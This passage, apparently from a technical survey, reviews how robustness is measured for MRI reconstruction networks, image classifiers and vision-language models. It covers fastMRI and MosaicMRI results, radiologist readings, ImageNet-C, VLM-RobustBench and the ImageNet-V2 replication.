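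Finally, Lin and Heckel trained networks on 13 datasets with 413,000 image slices and tested them on four others. They counted each viewing direction as a separate dataset, so the 13 come from eight collections. These networks clearly beat those trained on fastMRI alone, and scored as well on fastMRI. On one test set, side views of the brain from the CC-359 collection, VarNet came close to a version trained on that set. But the training data included top and front views from CC-359, so only the viewing direction was new. In many of their tests, a gap remained.

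Most of these scans show knees or brains. In *MosaicMRI*, Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) released 3,150 scans from 862 patients, covering the spine, shoulder, hip, ankle and other body parts. They trained VarNet on different collections and compared the results at eightfold acceleration. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Test scans | Trained on fastMRI | Trained on all of MosaicMRI | Trained on MosaicMRI knees |
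|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI | 36.90 | 35.89 | 33.13 |
| MosaicMRI, all parts | 34.76 | 38.57 | 35.81 |
| MosaicMRI, knees | 33.04 | 38.09 | 37.95 |

The network trained on all body parts beats the one trained only on knees by just 0.14 dB on MosaicMRI's knee scans, but by 2.76 dB on fastMRI, where the knee-only network's squared error is almost twice as large. Testing only on in-distribution data, such as the MosaicMRI knees, would have missed nearly all of this difference.

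The full collection also has about ten times as many training slices as its knee section, so part of the benefit may come from quantity. Arguello and colleagues tested this with small training sets of equal size, all of one image type (fat-suppressed proton density). For knees, 541 slices drawn at random from all body parts gave 32.95 dB, knee slices gave 33.40 dB, and similar-looking slices from any body part gave 33.75 dB. For shoulders, with 1,744 slices, the scores in the same order were 42.96, 42.81 and 43.63 dB. At equal size, random slices from all body parts had no consistent advantage over slices from the matching body part. Lin and Heckel likewise found that scores on new scans rose with their similarity to the nearest training images. A varied collection may help mainly because it is more likely to contain images similar to a new patient's scan.

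The fully trained VarNet did worse on scans from a weaker magnet, averaging 29.6 dB on 54 scans from a 0.55-tesla machine, compared with 38.6 dB on the 1.5-tesla scans. A weaker magnet gives noisier images, and no network in the comparison had trained on scans from one, so it is unknown how much of the drop such training would have prevented.

Arguello and colleagues also tried a generative model, LBM, at fourfold acceleration. With four generation steps, LBM scored 32.71 dB and VarNet scored 41.62 dB, which means LBM's squared error was nearly eight times as large. They suspect that LBM hallucinates because its output isn't checked against the measurements during training. The perception-distortion tradeoff can account for at most 3 dB of the 8.91 dB gap.

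All the MosaicMRI scans come from one site and one manufacturer, and no radiologist judged the results.

### What radiologists saw

The fastMRI challenges used radiologists to evaluate entries. In 2019, seven radiologists compared the four entries with the highest SSIM in each track against the full scans. In one knee, the reference showed a small osteophyte, a bony outgrowth, that was missing from all four reconstructions at fourfold acceleration. Knoll and colleagues caution that any method might have lost the osteophyte at that acceleration. At eightfold acceleration, a tear in the meniscus, the knee's cartilage pad, was no longer visible. In a more encouraging case, a metal implant distorted the scan but did not cause any entry to fail.

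The best entries at fourfold acceleration were almost impossible to rank. Their SSIM scores ranged from 0.927 to 0.928, and three of the seven radiologists ranked first an entry that the other four ranked last. Knoll and colleagues conclude that the images were probably equally good and that the radiologists were expressing personal taste.

For the 2020 brain MRI challenge, Muckley and colleagues asked six radiologists to rank the three finalists by how well their images showed disease. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the rankings match and would average about 0.17 if six people ranked at random. The radiologists' agreement was only 0.46 at fourfold acceleration and 0.39 at eightfold, mainly because two of the finalists were nearly indistinguishable.

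In 16 of the 18 cases, the entry with the highest SSIM also got the best average rank from the radiologists. SSIM can therefore identify a clear winner, but it does not show whether the winner is good enough. Several radiologists said they would not accept any of the eightfold images.

They said the same about the transfer track, in which competitors trained on Siemens scans and reconstructed scans from GE and Philips machines at fourfold acceleration. Agreement rose to 0.78 here because the entries differed more. Much of the trouble arose because the GE machine automatically discarded extra samples that Siemens and Philips machines keep. This alone can cut a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusts for it. Some failures to generalise therefore happen because nobody noticed a change in the forward model, and engineers can fix them without new training data.

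SSIM also rewards matching details that don't matter to doctors, such as the noise in the air around the head in the reference images. One team made that air almost black and lost about 0.3 SSIM. In the 2019 challenge, another team had built a separate model to put the noise back.

More seriously, some high-scoring images contained false anatomy. One fourfold reconstruction showed a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold reconstruction contained a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft, and a third image had a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). Some networks made an abnormality look normal. These errors occurred in ordinary scans, without the engineered disturbances of the stability experiments. Muckley and colleagues did not count how often they occurred.

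Buğday and colleagues tested whether standard scores could detect the false lines they had induced in fastMRI images. The PSNR, SSIM and normalised error of hallucinated reconstructions overlapped almost completely with those of reliable ones.

### How little a missing lesion changes the score

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate why this happens. Suppose a lesion fills a fraction f of the brain and a reconstruction erases it. The mean squared error over the whole brain is then

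MSE = f × MSE_lesion + (1 − f) × MSE_rest

Let r be the ratio of MSE_lesion to MSE_rest. If the lesion would otherwise have had the same error as the rest of the brain, erasing it multiplies the total error by 1 + f(r − 1). The loss of PSNR is

10 · log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Their main example is a small infarct, a patch of tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel. An infarct of 100 cubic millimetres has the volume of a sphere 5.8 mm across. In a brain of 1.4 litres, f is 0.0000714. Mai and colleagues assume r = 100, so f(r − 1) is 0.0071. The total squared error therefore rises by 0.7 percent, and PSNR falls by 0.03 dB. By comparison, the four nearly tied entries in the 2019 challenge differed by up to 0.19 dB.

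The answer depends on r, which is assumed rather than measured. At r = 100, a typical error inside the lesion is ten times as large as elsewhere. In a 40 dB reconstruction, the typical error is 1 percent of the maximum brightness, so r = 100 corresponds to an infarct that differs from its surroundings by 10 percent of the maximum. If the infarct differs by 30 percent, r is 900.

| Lesion volume (mm³) | Diameter as a sphere (mm) | PSNR loss if r = 100 (dB) | PSNR loss if r = 900 (dB) |
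|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 9.8 | 0.15 | 1.21 |

Even a loss of 0.27 dB would be hard to notice because scores vary so much between scans. VarNet's PSNR on MosaicMRI at fourfold acceleration, for example, had a standard deviation of 4.25 dB. The problem would be obvious if PSNR were measured only inside the lesion, where it falls by 20 dB when r = 100. Darestani et al. and Lin and Heckel scored abnormal regions separately, but this requires someone to mark the lesions first.

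Mai and colleagues then searched seven databases and reviewed how 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction evaluated their methods. Only 18, or 6.8 percent, recorded both a fidelity score, such as PSNR or SSIM, and a reader's judgement on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between such a score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments. Among studies of generative models, 39 percent mentioned hallucination or instability, but only 11 percent used readers. None of the public datasets named in the studies was designed to cover acute stroke or bleeding in the brain, so a method could lead every public ranking without being tested on those cases.

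The 6.8 percent figure is a lower bound because the reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and keywords. They found a fidelity score in only 84 of the 263 studies, which they call implausibly low compared with actual practice. They confirmed that 57 studies used human readers. If all 57 had also reported a fidelity score, the share would be 22 percent. The reviewers also did not measure how consistently they assigned the labels.

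Neither the review nor the calculation shows how often reconstructions erase lesions. The review counts what researchers measured, and the calculation proves only that a lesion can vanish with little effect on PSNR.

A clinical comparison described by Mai and colleagues addresses that question more directly. Two radiologists read 66 pairs of brain examinations, each consisting of a ten-minute scan and a two-minute scan reconstructed with machine learning. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 pairs. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent infarct was less visible on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the network may not have caused the difference, and one case is too few to estimate how often such differences occur.

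### Errors that look like anatomy

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose defining a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person reading the image. They call it "impactful" if it harms performance on the task at hand and "benign" if it does not. The same false detail may fool a patient but not a specialist, or affect one diagnosis but not another.

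Plausibility matters because doctors have learned to recognise the usual faults of older methods. A radiologist can easily see streaks across a computed tomography (CT) scan and trace them to the scanner. Granstedt and colleagues contrast these streaks with a CT image that a network enlarged fourfold, adding two loops of bowel and spots resembling plaque. The additions became evident only when compared with the full-quality image, which a hospital would not have if it had measured less to save time or radiation. A device could therefore make fewer harmful errors than its predecessor and still lead to worse care, if doctors catch fewer of them. Granstedt and colleagues also cite a 2024 clinical report in which a deep-learning reconstruction inserted a false separation of cartilage into a joint scan.

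Granstedt and colleagues write that hallucinations "can not be fully removed" because they are intrinsic to neural networks. The instability theorems support a narrower claim, about any method that recovers details that have little effect on the measurements. Granstedt and colleagues also stress that a device need not be perfect to be useful. They recommend testing whether readers or algorithms can still detect and measure disease in the reconstructed images, using scans from patients whose diagnoses were established by follow-up. Such a test is not yet possible for acute stroke with public raw data. Mai and colleagues found no dataset that combines the scanner's measurements with independently confirmed acute lesions.

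## Measuring recognition with computer-altered images

Recognition is easier to score than restoration because a classifier's label is either right or wrong. A photograph of a bicycle still shows a bicycle after it is blurred, so researchers can degrade labeled photographs by computer and count how many more of them the classifier gets wrong.

### ImageNet-C

The standard corruption test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It starts from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. A program alters each photograph in 15 ways:

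- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels).
- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes in five strengths, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use these corruptions only for testing, not for training, because testing a network on fog after training it on fog shows little about how it will handle an unfamiliar degradation. For tuning, they supply four other corruptions, including speckle noise and spattered mud.

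Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an early neural network for ImageNet. Let E_s,c be the percentage of images that a network f labels wrongly under corruption c at strength s. The corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σₛ E_s,c(f) / Σₛ E_s,c(AlexNet)

Researchers multiply this by 100, so AlexNet always scores 100. Lower scores are better. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

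A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on foggy ones too. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error, leaving only the increase:

relative CE_c(f) = Σₛ [E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σₛ [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

### A better score without a smaller drop

The two scores can disagree about whether a newer network is more robust.

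| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Gaussian noise raises AlexNet's error from 43.5 percent on clean photographs to an average of 88.6 percent, an increase of 45.1 points. ResNet-50's corruption error under the same noise is 80, so its average error is about 70.9 percent, which is 47.0 points above its clean error of 23.9 percent. Its relative corruption error is 47.0/45.1, or 104. If ResNet-50 had lost exactly as many points as AlexNet, its average error would have been 69.0 percent and its corruption error 78. Its advantage over AlexNet under noise therefore comes entirely from its better clean accuracy, and is slightly smaller than its advantage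 on clean photographs.

From results like these, Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, but this conclusion depends on measuring the drop in accuracy in points. Under noise, AlexNet kept a fifth of its 56.5 points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 38 percent of its 76.1. Measured by the share kept, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. The choice between the two measures is not purely technical. For someone who needs correct labels in fog, the remaining accuracy matters more.

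The results for later networks are clearer. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50 is only one point better than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, yet its mCE is 8.5 points lower.

### What an average hides

ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105 is an average of very different results. Its relative error is 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic stretching. The average also gives every corruption the same weight, even though snow is irrelevant to a camera inside a warehouse. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but nobody has measured those frequencies for most uses. An engineer who knows the conditions of use can learn more from the 15 separate scores.

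Averaging over strengths hides something else, because one network may do better in light snow and another in heavy snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested this with 14 changes whose strength they could raise gradually. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. Simple programs draw these badly, so a diffusion model generates the images. For each class and each change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights:

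new weights = original weights + s × adjustments

Raising s from zero adds more snow to the same scene. The adjustments apply only during the last three quarters of the generation steps, after the generator has set the rough layout, so the object keeps its shape.

A strong adjustment can also destroy the object in an image, and a classifier should not be penalized for missing an object that is no longer there. Dünkel and colleagues therefore ran four automatic checks and discarded any image that failed two of them. On images that people had labelled, this filter removed 88 percent of those that no longer showed their class and 12 percent of those that did. An earlier method removed 90 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second, so it also discarded many images that were merely difficult. The final test set has 32,028 images at each of six strengths, one of which is no change.

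In the painting style, the ranking of the networks changed with the strength of the alteration. A standard vision transformer, ViT, lost the least accuracy at low strength but did worse than the other networks at high strength. In the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. A test at one strength may therefore not show which network is best at another.

Increasing a change gradually also gives each image a failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. Under snow, failures accumulate slowly as the strength increases, while in the cartoon style many images fail suddenly at about s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers may switch to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is defensible for a drawing of a dog, so part of the sudden drop in accuracy may occur because more than one label fits the image, rather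 than because of poor vision.

Their results also show that robustness depends heavily on training. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers with the same design but different training recipes, and their average relative corruption errors are 0.926 and 0.610, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that a newer type of network, the visual state-space model, is more robust than transformers. However, the only one in this comparison, VMamba, scored 0.574, and the difference between it and DeiT3 is about a ninth of the difference between DeiT3 and ViT.

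### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about a picture from the question alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured this in *VLM-RobustBench* by removing the picture. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover the nine models that answered without reasoning first. Without the pictures, these models lost an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, a test of general visual questions, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions with ten possible answers.

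The test has 42 image changes at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over the nine models.

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement, strongest | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic stretching, strongest | 25.3 | 8.6 |
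| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur, weakest | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirroring left and right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Removing colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Most settings reduced accuracy only slightly. At the weakest strength, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and change lowered MMBench accuracy by at most one point. Even the strongest JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than a point on average for the Qwen and InternVL families. Molmo2-8B had the largest drop, losing 33.9 points under the strongest enlargement from an accuracy of 88.4 percent on unaltered images.

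A loss of 10 points means more on a test where the picture matters less. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by what the picture was worth:

share of visual benefit lost = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no picture)

The pictures in MMBench raise Molmo2-8B's score by 48.4 points, so the strongest enlargement removed 70 percent of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, elastic stretching removed slightly more than 100 percent of the gain for Qwen3-VL-4B, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial". But the pictures raised this model's score by only 7.1 points and the stretching lowered it by 7.4, a difference of about two questions out of 532.

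Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models handle meaning well but are easily disrupted by spatial changes. They suspect that stretching and enlargement disturb the small square patches the models divide a picture into, though they did not test this explanation. Mirroring and colour inversion are weaker evidence, because the scoring keeps the original answer even when the alteration changes it. If a question asks which object is on the left, for example, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer. Scores fell most, on average, for questions about image style, and inverting a photograph's colours arguably changes its style.

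They also find that a stronger change often does less harm than a weaker one. This happened at least once in 30 percent of the sequences on MMBench and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals could be due to chance, since a single question can produce one. The result for frosted-glass blur is more convincing. In the Qwen family, the average loss fell from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points as the blur grew stronger, and the InternVL family showed the same pattern.

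Reasoning at length did not keep the models accurate on altered pictures. On clean MMMU-Pro pictures, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0 percent and the direct version 35.2 percent. Under the strongest enlargement, they scored 26.9 and about 26.3 percent, so the reasoning version lost nearly all of its advantage.

### Does size help?

Larger models in this group were not consistently more robust. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8 percent of the settings, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so in 5.3 percent. For InternVL3.5, the figures were 9.8, 8.3 and 9.0 percent at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The differences between families were larger. Strong shot noise, for example, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen family's by 5.1.

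These results do not rule out an effect of model size. Each family has at most three sizes, and the largest model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The average loss on MMBench shrank slightly with size in all three families that allow a comparison, though on MMMU-Pro it grew with size for Qwen.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models further apart in size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M. With blurred images, each model gave 3 fewer correct answers out of 100. But the larger model was compressed, and after a further test Erol attributed three points of its sensitivity to blur to the compression.

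Model size has a clearer benefit among ordinary classifiers. In CNS-Bench, the relative corruption error of DeiT3 falls from 0.747 for the small version to 0.582 for the largest. Dünkel and colleagues attribute part of this drop to higher accuracy on unchanged images.

### Closed models and scientific questions

The companies that sell the best-known models do not publish the models' weights, but researchers can still test these models by sending them altered pictures. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash this way, along with four open models. Newer models have since replaced all three closed ones, so the results do not describe the leading models at the end of 2026.

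The questions are multiple-choice problems in chemistry and mathematics. Rehman and Shafique blurred the pictures, lowered their contrast, rotated them or cropped them to the centre, applying each change at four strengths. In a separate test they removed more and more of each picture from one side. The table shows accuracy in percent on ScienceQA-Chemistry, the easier of the two chemistry sets.

| Model | Clean | Blur, contrast, rotation and centre crop | Part removed from one side |
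|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7 | 73.7 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

Among the models that scored high on unaltered images, InternVL2.5-8B had the smallest loss in the first test, but it lost half its accuracy in the second. A model that resists blur may therefore still do badly when parts of the image are missing. However, removing part of a diagram can remove the information needed for the answer, in which case any model can only guess.

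The scores for the closed models need more caution. Claude Opus 4.7 was ten points more accurate with part of the picture missing than with the whole picture. On MMJEE-Chemistry, the harder set, it scored 0 percent on clean pictures, which is worse than random guessing should do. Rehman and Shafique argue that this is not an implementation error because repeated runs gave the same result. But a fault in how their program reads the answers would also repeat, so the 0 percent score is poor evidence of how well the model interprets images or knows chemistry.

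The sets also appear to be small. The MMJEE percentages are consistent with a set of 46 questions, and most of the ScienceQA-Chemistry percentages with a set of 94. Gemini could not have scored exactly 58.0 percent on 94 questions, so it probably answered a different selection. If GPT-4.1 answered 94, its loss of 4.9 points equals between four and five questions.

Rehman and Shafique also combine four measures into one robustness index: the proportional loss of accuracy, the change in how well confidence matches accuracy, the loss of variety in the answers, and a weighted count of new failures. The proportional loss is divided by clean accuracy, so it is undefined for a model whose clean accuracy is zero. The plain accuracies are easier to interpret than the index.

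### Comparing the same image before and after

All the scores so far compare totals, but Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a test that follows individual photographs as they change slightly from one frame to the next. When the frames differed only slightly in scale, the network ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time.

The same comparison is possible in any corruption test, because every altered image has an original. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort the images into five groups:

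- **h**: right before the change and wrong after it.
- **r**: wrong before and right after.
- **k**: right both times.
- **s**: wrong both times, with the same answer.
- **w**: wrong both times, with different answers.

If each letter stands for a share of the images, accuracy is h + k before the change and r + k after it. Therefore

loss of accuracy = h − r

share of answers that changed = h + r + w

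Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. In VLM-RobustBench, spreading out the brightness values of MMMU-Pro images (histogram equalisation) turned 2.7 percent of answers from right to wrong and 2.6 percent from wrong to right. The net loss was 0.1 points, less than one question per model, although about 28 questions per model switched between right and wrong. Some of the corrections are probably lucky guesses, and they do not help a user who relied on an answer that became wrong.

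The link between the two answers matters even more when a system acts only on confident answers. In an example adapted from Wei and colleagues, a program accepts answers with at least 80 percent confidence and sends the rest to a person. Before the change, a model answers "cat" for two photographs of cats, with 90 percent confidence for one and 60 percent for the other. Afterwards, it answers "cat" with 60 percent confidence for one of them and "dog" with 80 percent for the other. Either way, accuracy falls from two out of two to one out of two.

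If the first photograph is the one that dropped to 60 percent, the program has lost a correct answer it used to accept and now accepts an error on a photograph that used to go to a person. If the first photograph is the one now labelled "dog", an accepted correct answer has become an accepted error. The accuracies and all five counts are the same in both cases, so a reader can distinguish them only by using the linked records.

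Wei and colleagues prove that knowing how many images in each class stay correct bounds the share of lost acceptances as tightly as knowing all five counts. For accepted answers that become accepted errors, all five counts can give a narrower range, and they did so in 195 of 450 combinations of model and condition. Even then, the exact figure often remained unknown, but publishing the individual answers would reveal it with almost no extra effort.

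### From simulated changes to real ones

Corruption tests, like the controlled experiments on restoration, change little besides the degradation, but the degradation is simulated. Web-scale training collections probably also contain many of these corruptions, which is one reason researchers built newer tests such as LAION-C.

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real weather using OOD-CV, a set of real photographs in unusual conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training images. On generated images, accuracy stayed at about 95 percent up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with the largest drop in fog. Even at a strength of 3.0, it remained higher than on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as size, noise and image quality. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not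 to use a score on simulated fog to predict performance on a foggy road, where several problems occur together.

Further training on the generated images improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real artworks and other renditions, by more than 10 percent. This suggests that the generated styles have something in common with real ones.

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test on individual images. They used ImageNet photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again under many conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it had labelled correctly and applied nine computed corruptions at two strengths. They then ranked the images by the average probability the classifier gave to the correct class after corruption. If the computed changes resemble the real ones, the classifier should mislabel the rephotographed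 versions of images with a low average more often.

Under the milder conditions, the 20 percent of images ranked riskiest using the corruptions contained 67 percent of the failures on screen photographs and 45 percent of those on prints, compared with about 20 percent for a random fifth. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the original image found 58 and 36 percent, so the corruptions added information beyond the clean image. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores of images within the same class, most of the predictive power disappeared, which showed that the method was detecting weaknesses of individual images, not just difficult classes.

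For the most extreme photographs of prints, the prediction was barely better than chance. An image that failed had a worse score than one that survived in 51 percent of comparisons. Predicting failures on individual images also does not guarantee that corruption scores rank models correctly. When Wei and colleagues used the computed corruptions to predict a model's overall accuracy on the real photographs, the benefit of linking images depended on the target and on the simpler method used for comparison.

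Wei and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Hendrycks and others, say that robustness to synthetic changes need not carry over uniformly to natural shifts. Their own photographs of prints cannot settle that question, because each photograph keeps the scene, viewpoint and label of the original image.

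## Measuring recognition with newly collected images

A natural shift test uses unaltered images collected in a different way, place or time from the training data. The differences are real, but the collectors cannot change one factor while keeping the others fixed, so a fall in accuracy can have several causes.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

The mildest natural shift test repeats the original collection. By 2019 researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade, and the reported accuracies might have applied only to those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set, ImageNet-V2, with the original procedure:

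1. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes and kept photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals.
2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select the ones that contained the class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.
3. They mixed original ImageNet photographs into the grids, which gave selection frequencies for those as well.
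4. For each class they drew ten new photographs with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, and removed any with wrong labels by hand.

Accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average on the newly collected photographs than on the original ones. The model that was most accurate on the original photographs dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point of the difference.

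The ranking of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 came 21st on both sets, AlexNet came 64th on both, and the original leader came third. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test set, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained less on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that such tuning is unlikely to have caused the drop, though they note that the pattern would also appear if every model's score had been inflated by the same amount.

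They suspected the choice of photographs instead, and made two more test sets from the same Flickr pool.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

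The researchers reviewed the labels in all three sets, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them. Nearly all the neural networks in the study fall within an accuracy range about that wide.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score and keep the order. Give each photograph a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

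accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Suppose image difficulty has variance 1 in both test sets and its mean rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier that scored 80 percent now scores 69, and one that scored 90 now scores 82. If we convert every accuracy to the probit scale by applying the inverse of Φ, and plot new accuracy against old, all classifiers fall on a straight line. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

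### How noise in the selection made the photographs harder

The new photographs were supposed to match the old ones in selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the two sets did not match, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a photograph.

Suppose seven of ten workers select a picture. The share of all workers who would select it might be 60 percent or 80. Many raw Flickr results are poor examples of their class, so seven votes for a Flickr picture more often overstate its true share than understate it. The ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality check, so seven votes for one of them more often understate its true share. Matching pictures by votes therefore tends to pair a harder new picture with an easier old one, even though the noise in the votes isn't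 skewed towards either dataset.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which n workers rate each picture and two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the frequency curves. The new test set then has the frequencies of a mixture:

[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × raw Flickr results

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, unfiltered Flickr images make up 29 percent of the mixture, a share that would fall to 9 percent with 40 workers.

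Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones. In the first study, the new pictures had scored two points higher than the old. Reweighting the new pictures to match the old in measured frequency cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 workers cut it to 4.6 points by one method and to 3.6 ± 1.5 points by a more detailed one. By the last estimate, differences in selection frequency explain about 70 percent of the drop in accuracy. The original data also support this explanation. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 points to 14.

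The correction changes the explanation for the drop in accuracy, but the classifiers still make more mistakes on the harder photographs. Most of the drop comes from a larger share of difficult pictures, which leaves little to attribute to heavy tuning or a subtle change in the source. A picture can have a low selection frequency because the object is hard to see or because people disagree about the class, and only the first is a fair test of vision. The near-constant ranking of the classifiers does not depend on these explanations, so it is the more reliable result.

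### What other tests change

To vary how objects appear, ObjectNet's collectors had people photograph household objects at home in assigned rooms, positions and viewing angles, so a chair might be lying on its back. WILDS is a group of tests drawn from practical uses of machine learning. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes and uses three of them.

| Test | What differs from the training images | Task |
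|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A second collection by the original method | ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| ObjectNet | Background, viewpoint and position of the object | 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-R | The medium: paintings, cartoons, sketches, sculptures | 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Only photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 ImageNet classes |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 after training on 2002 to 2013, scored on the worst region | Use of land or buildings |
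| iWildCam-WILDS | Wildlife cameras at new places, with other angles, lighting and backgrounds | Animal species |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue slides from a new hospital, with other stains and scanners | Tumour or no tumour |

A model that handles one of these changes well may not handle another. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve networks of the same design whose main training used no labels. DINO and SwAV led on ImageNet, with 75.1 and 75.0 percent, and kept the top two places on ImageNet-V2. On the artworks in ImageNet-R, they came seventh and eighth, with 18.9 and 18.7 percent. MoCo, which was third on ImageNet with 74.4 percent, came first on ImageNet-R with 24.4 percent.

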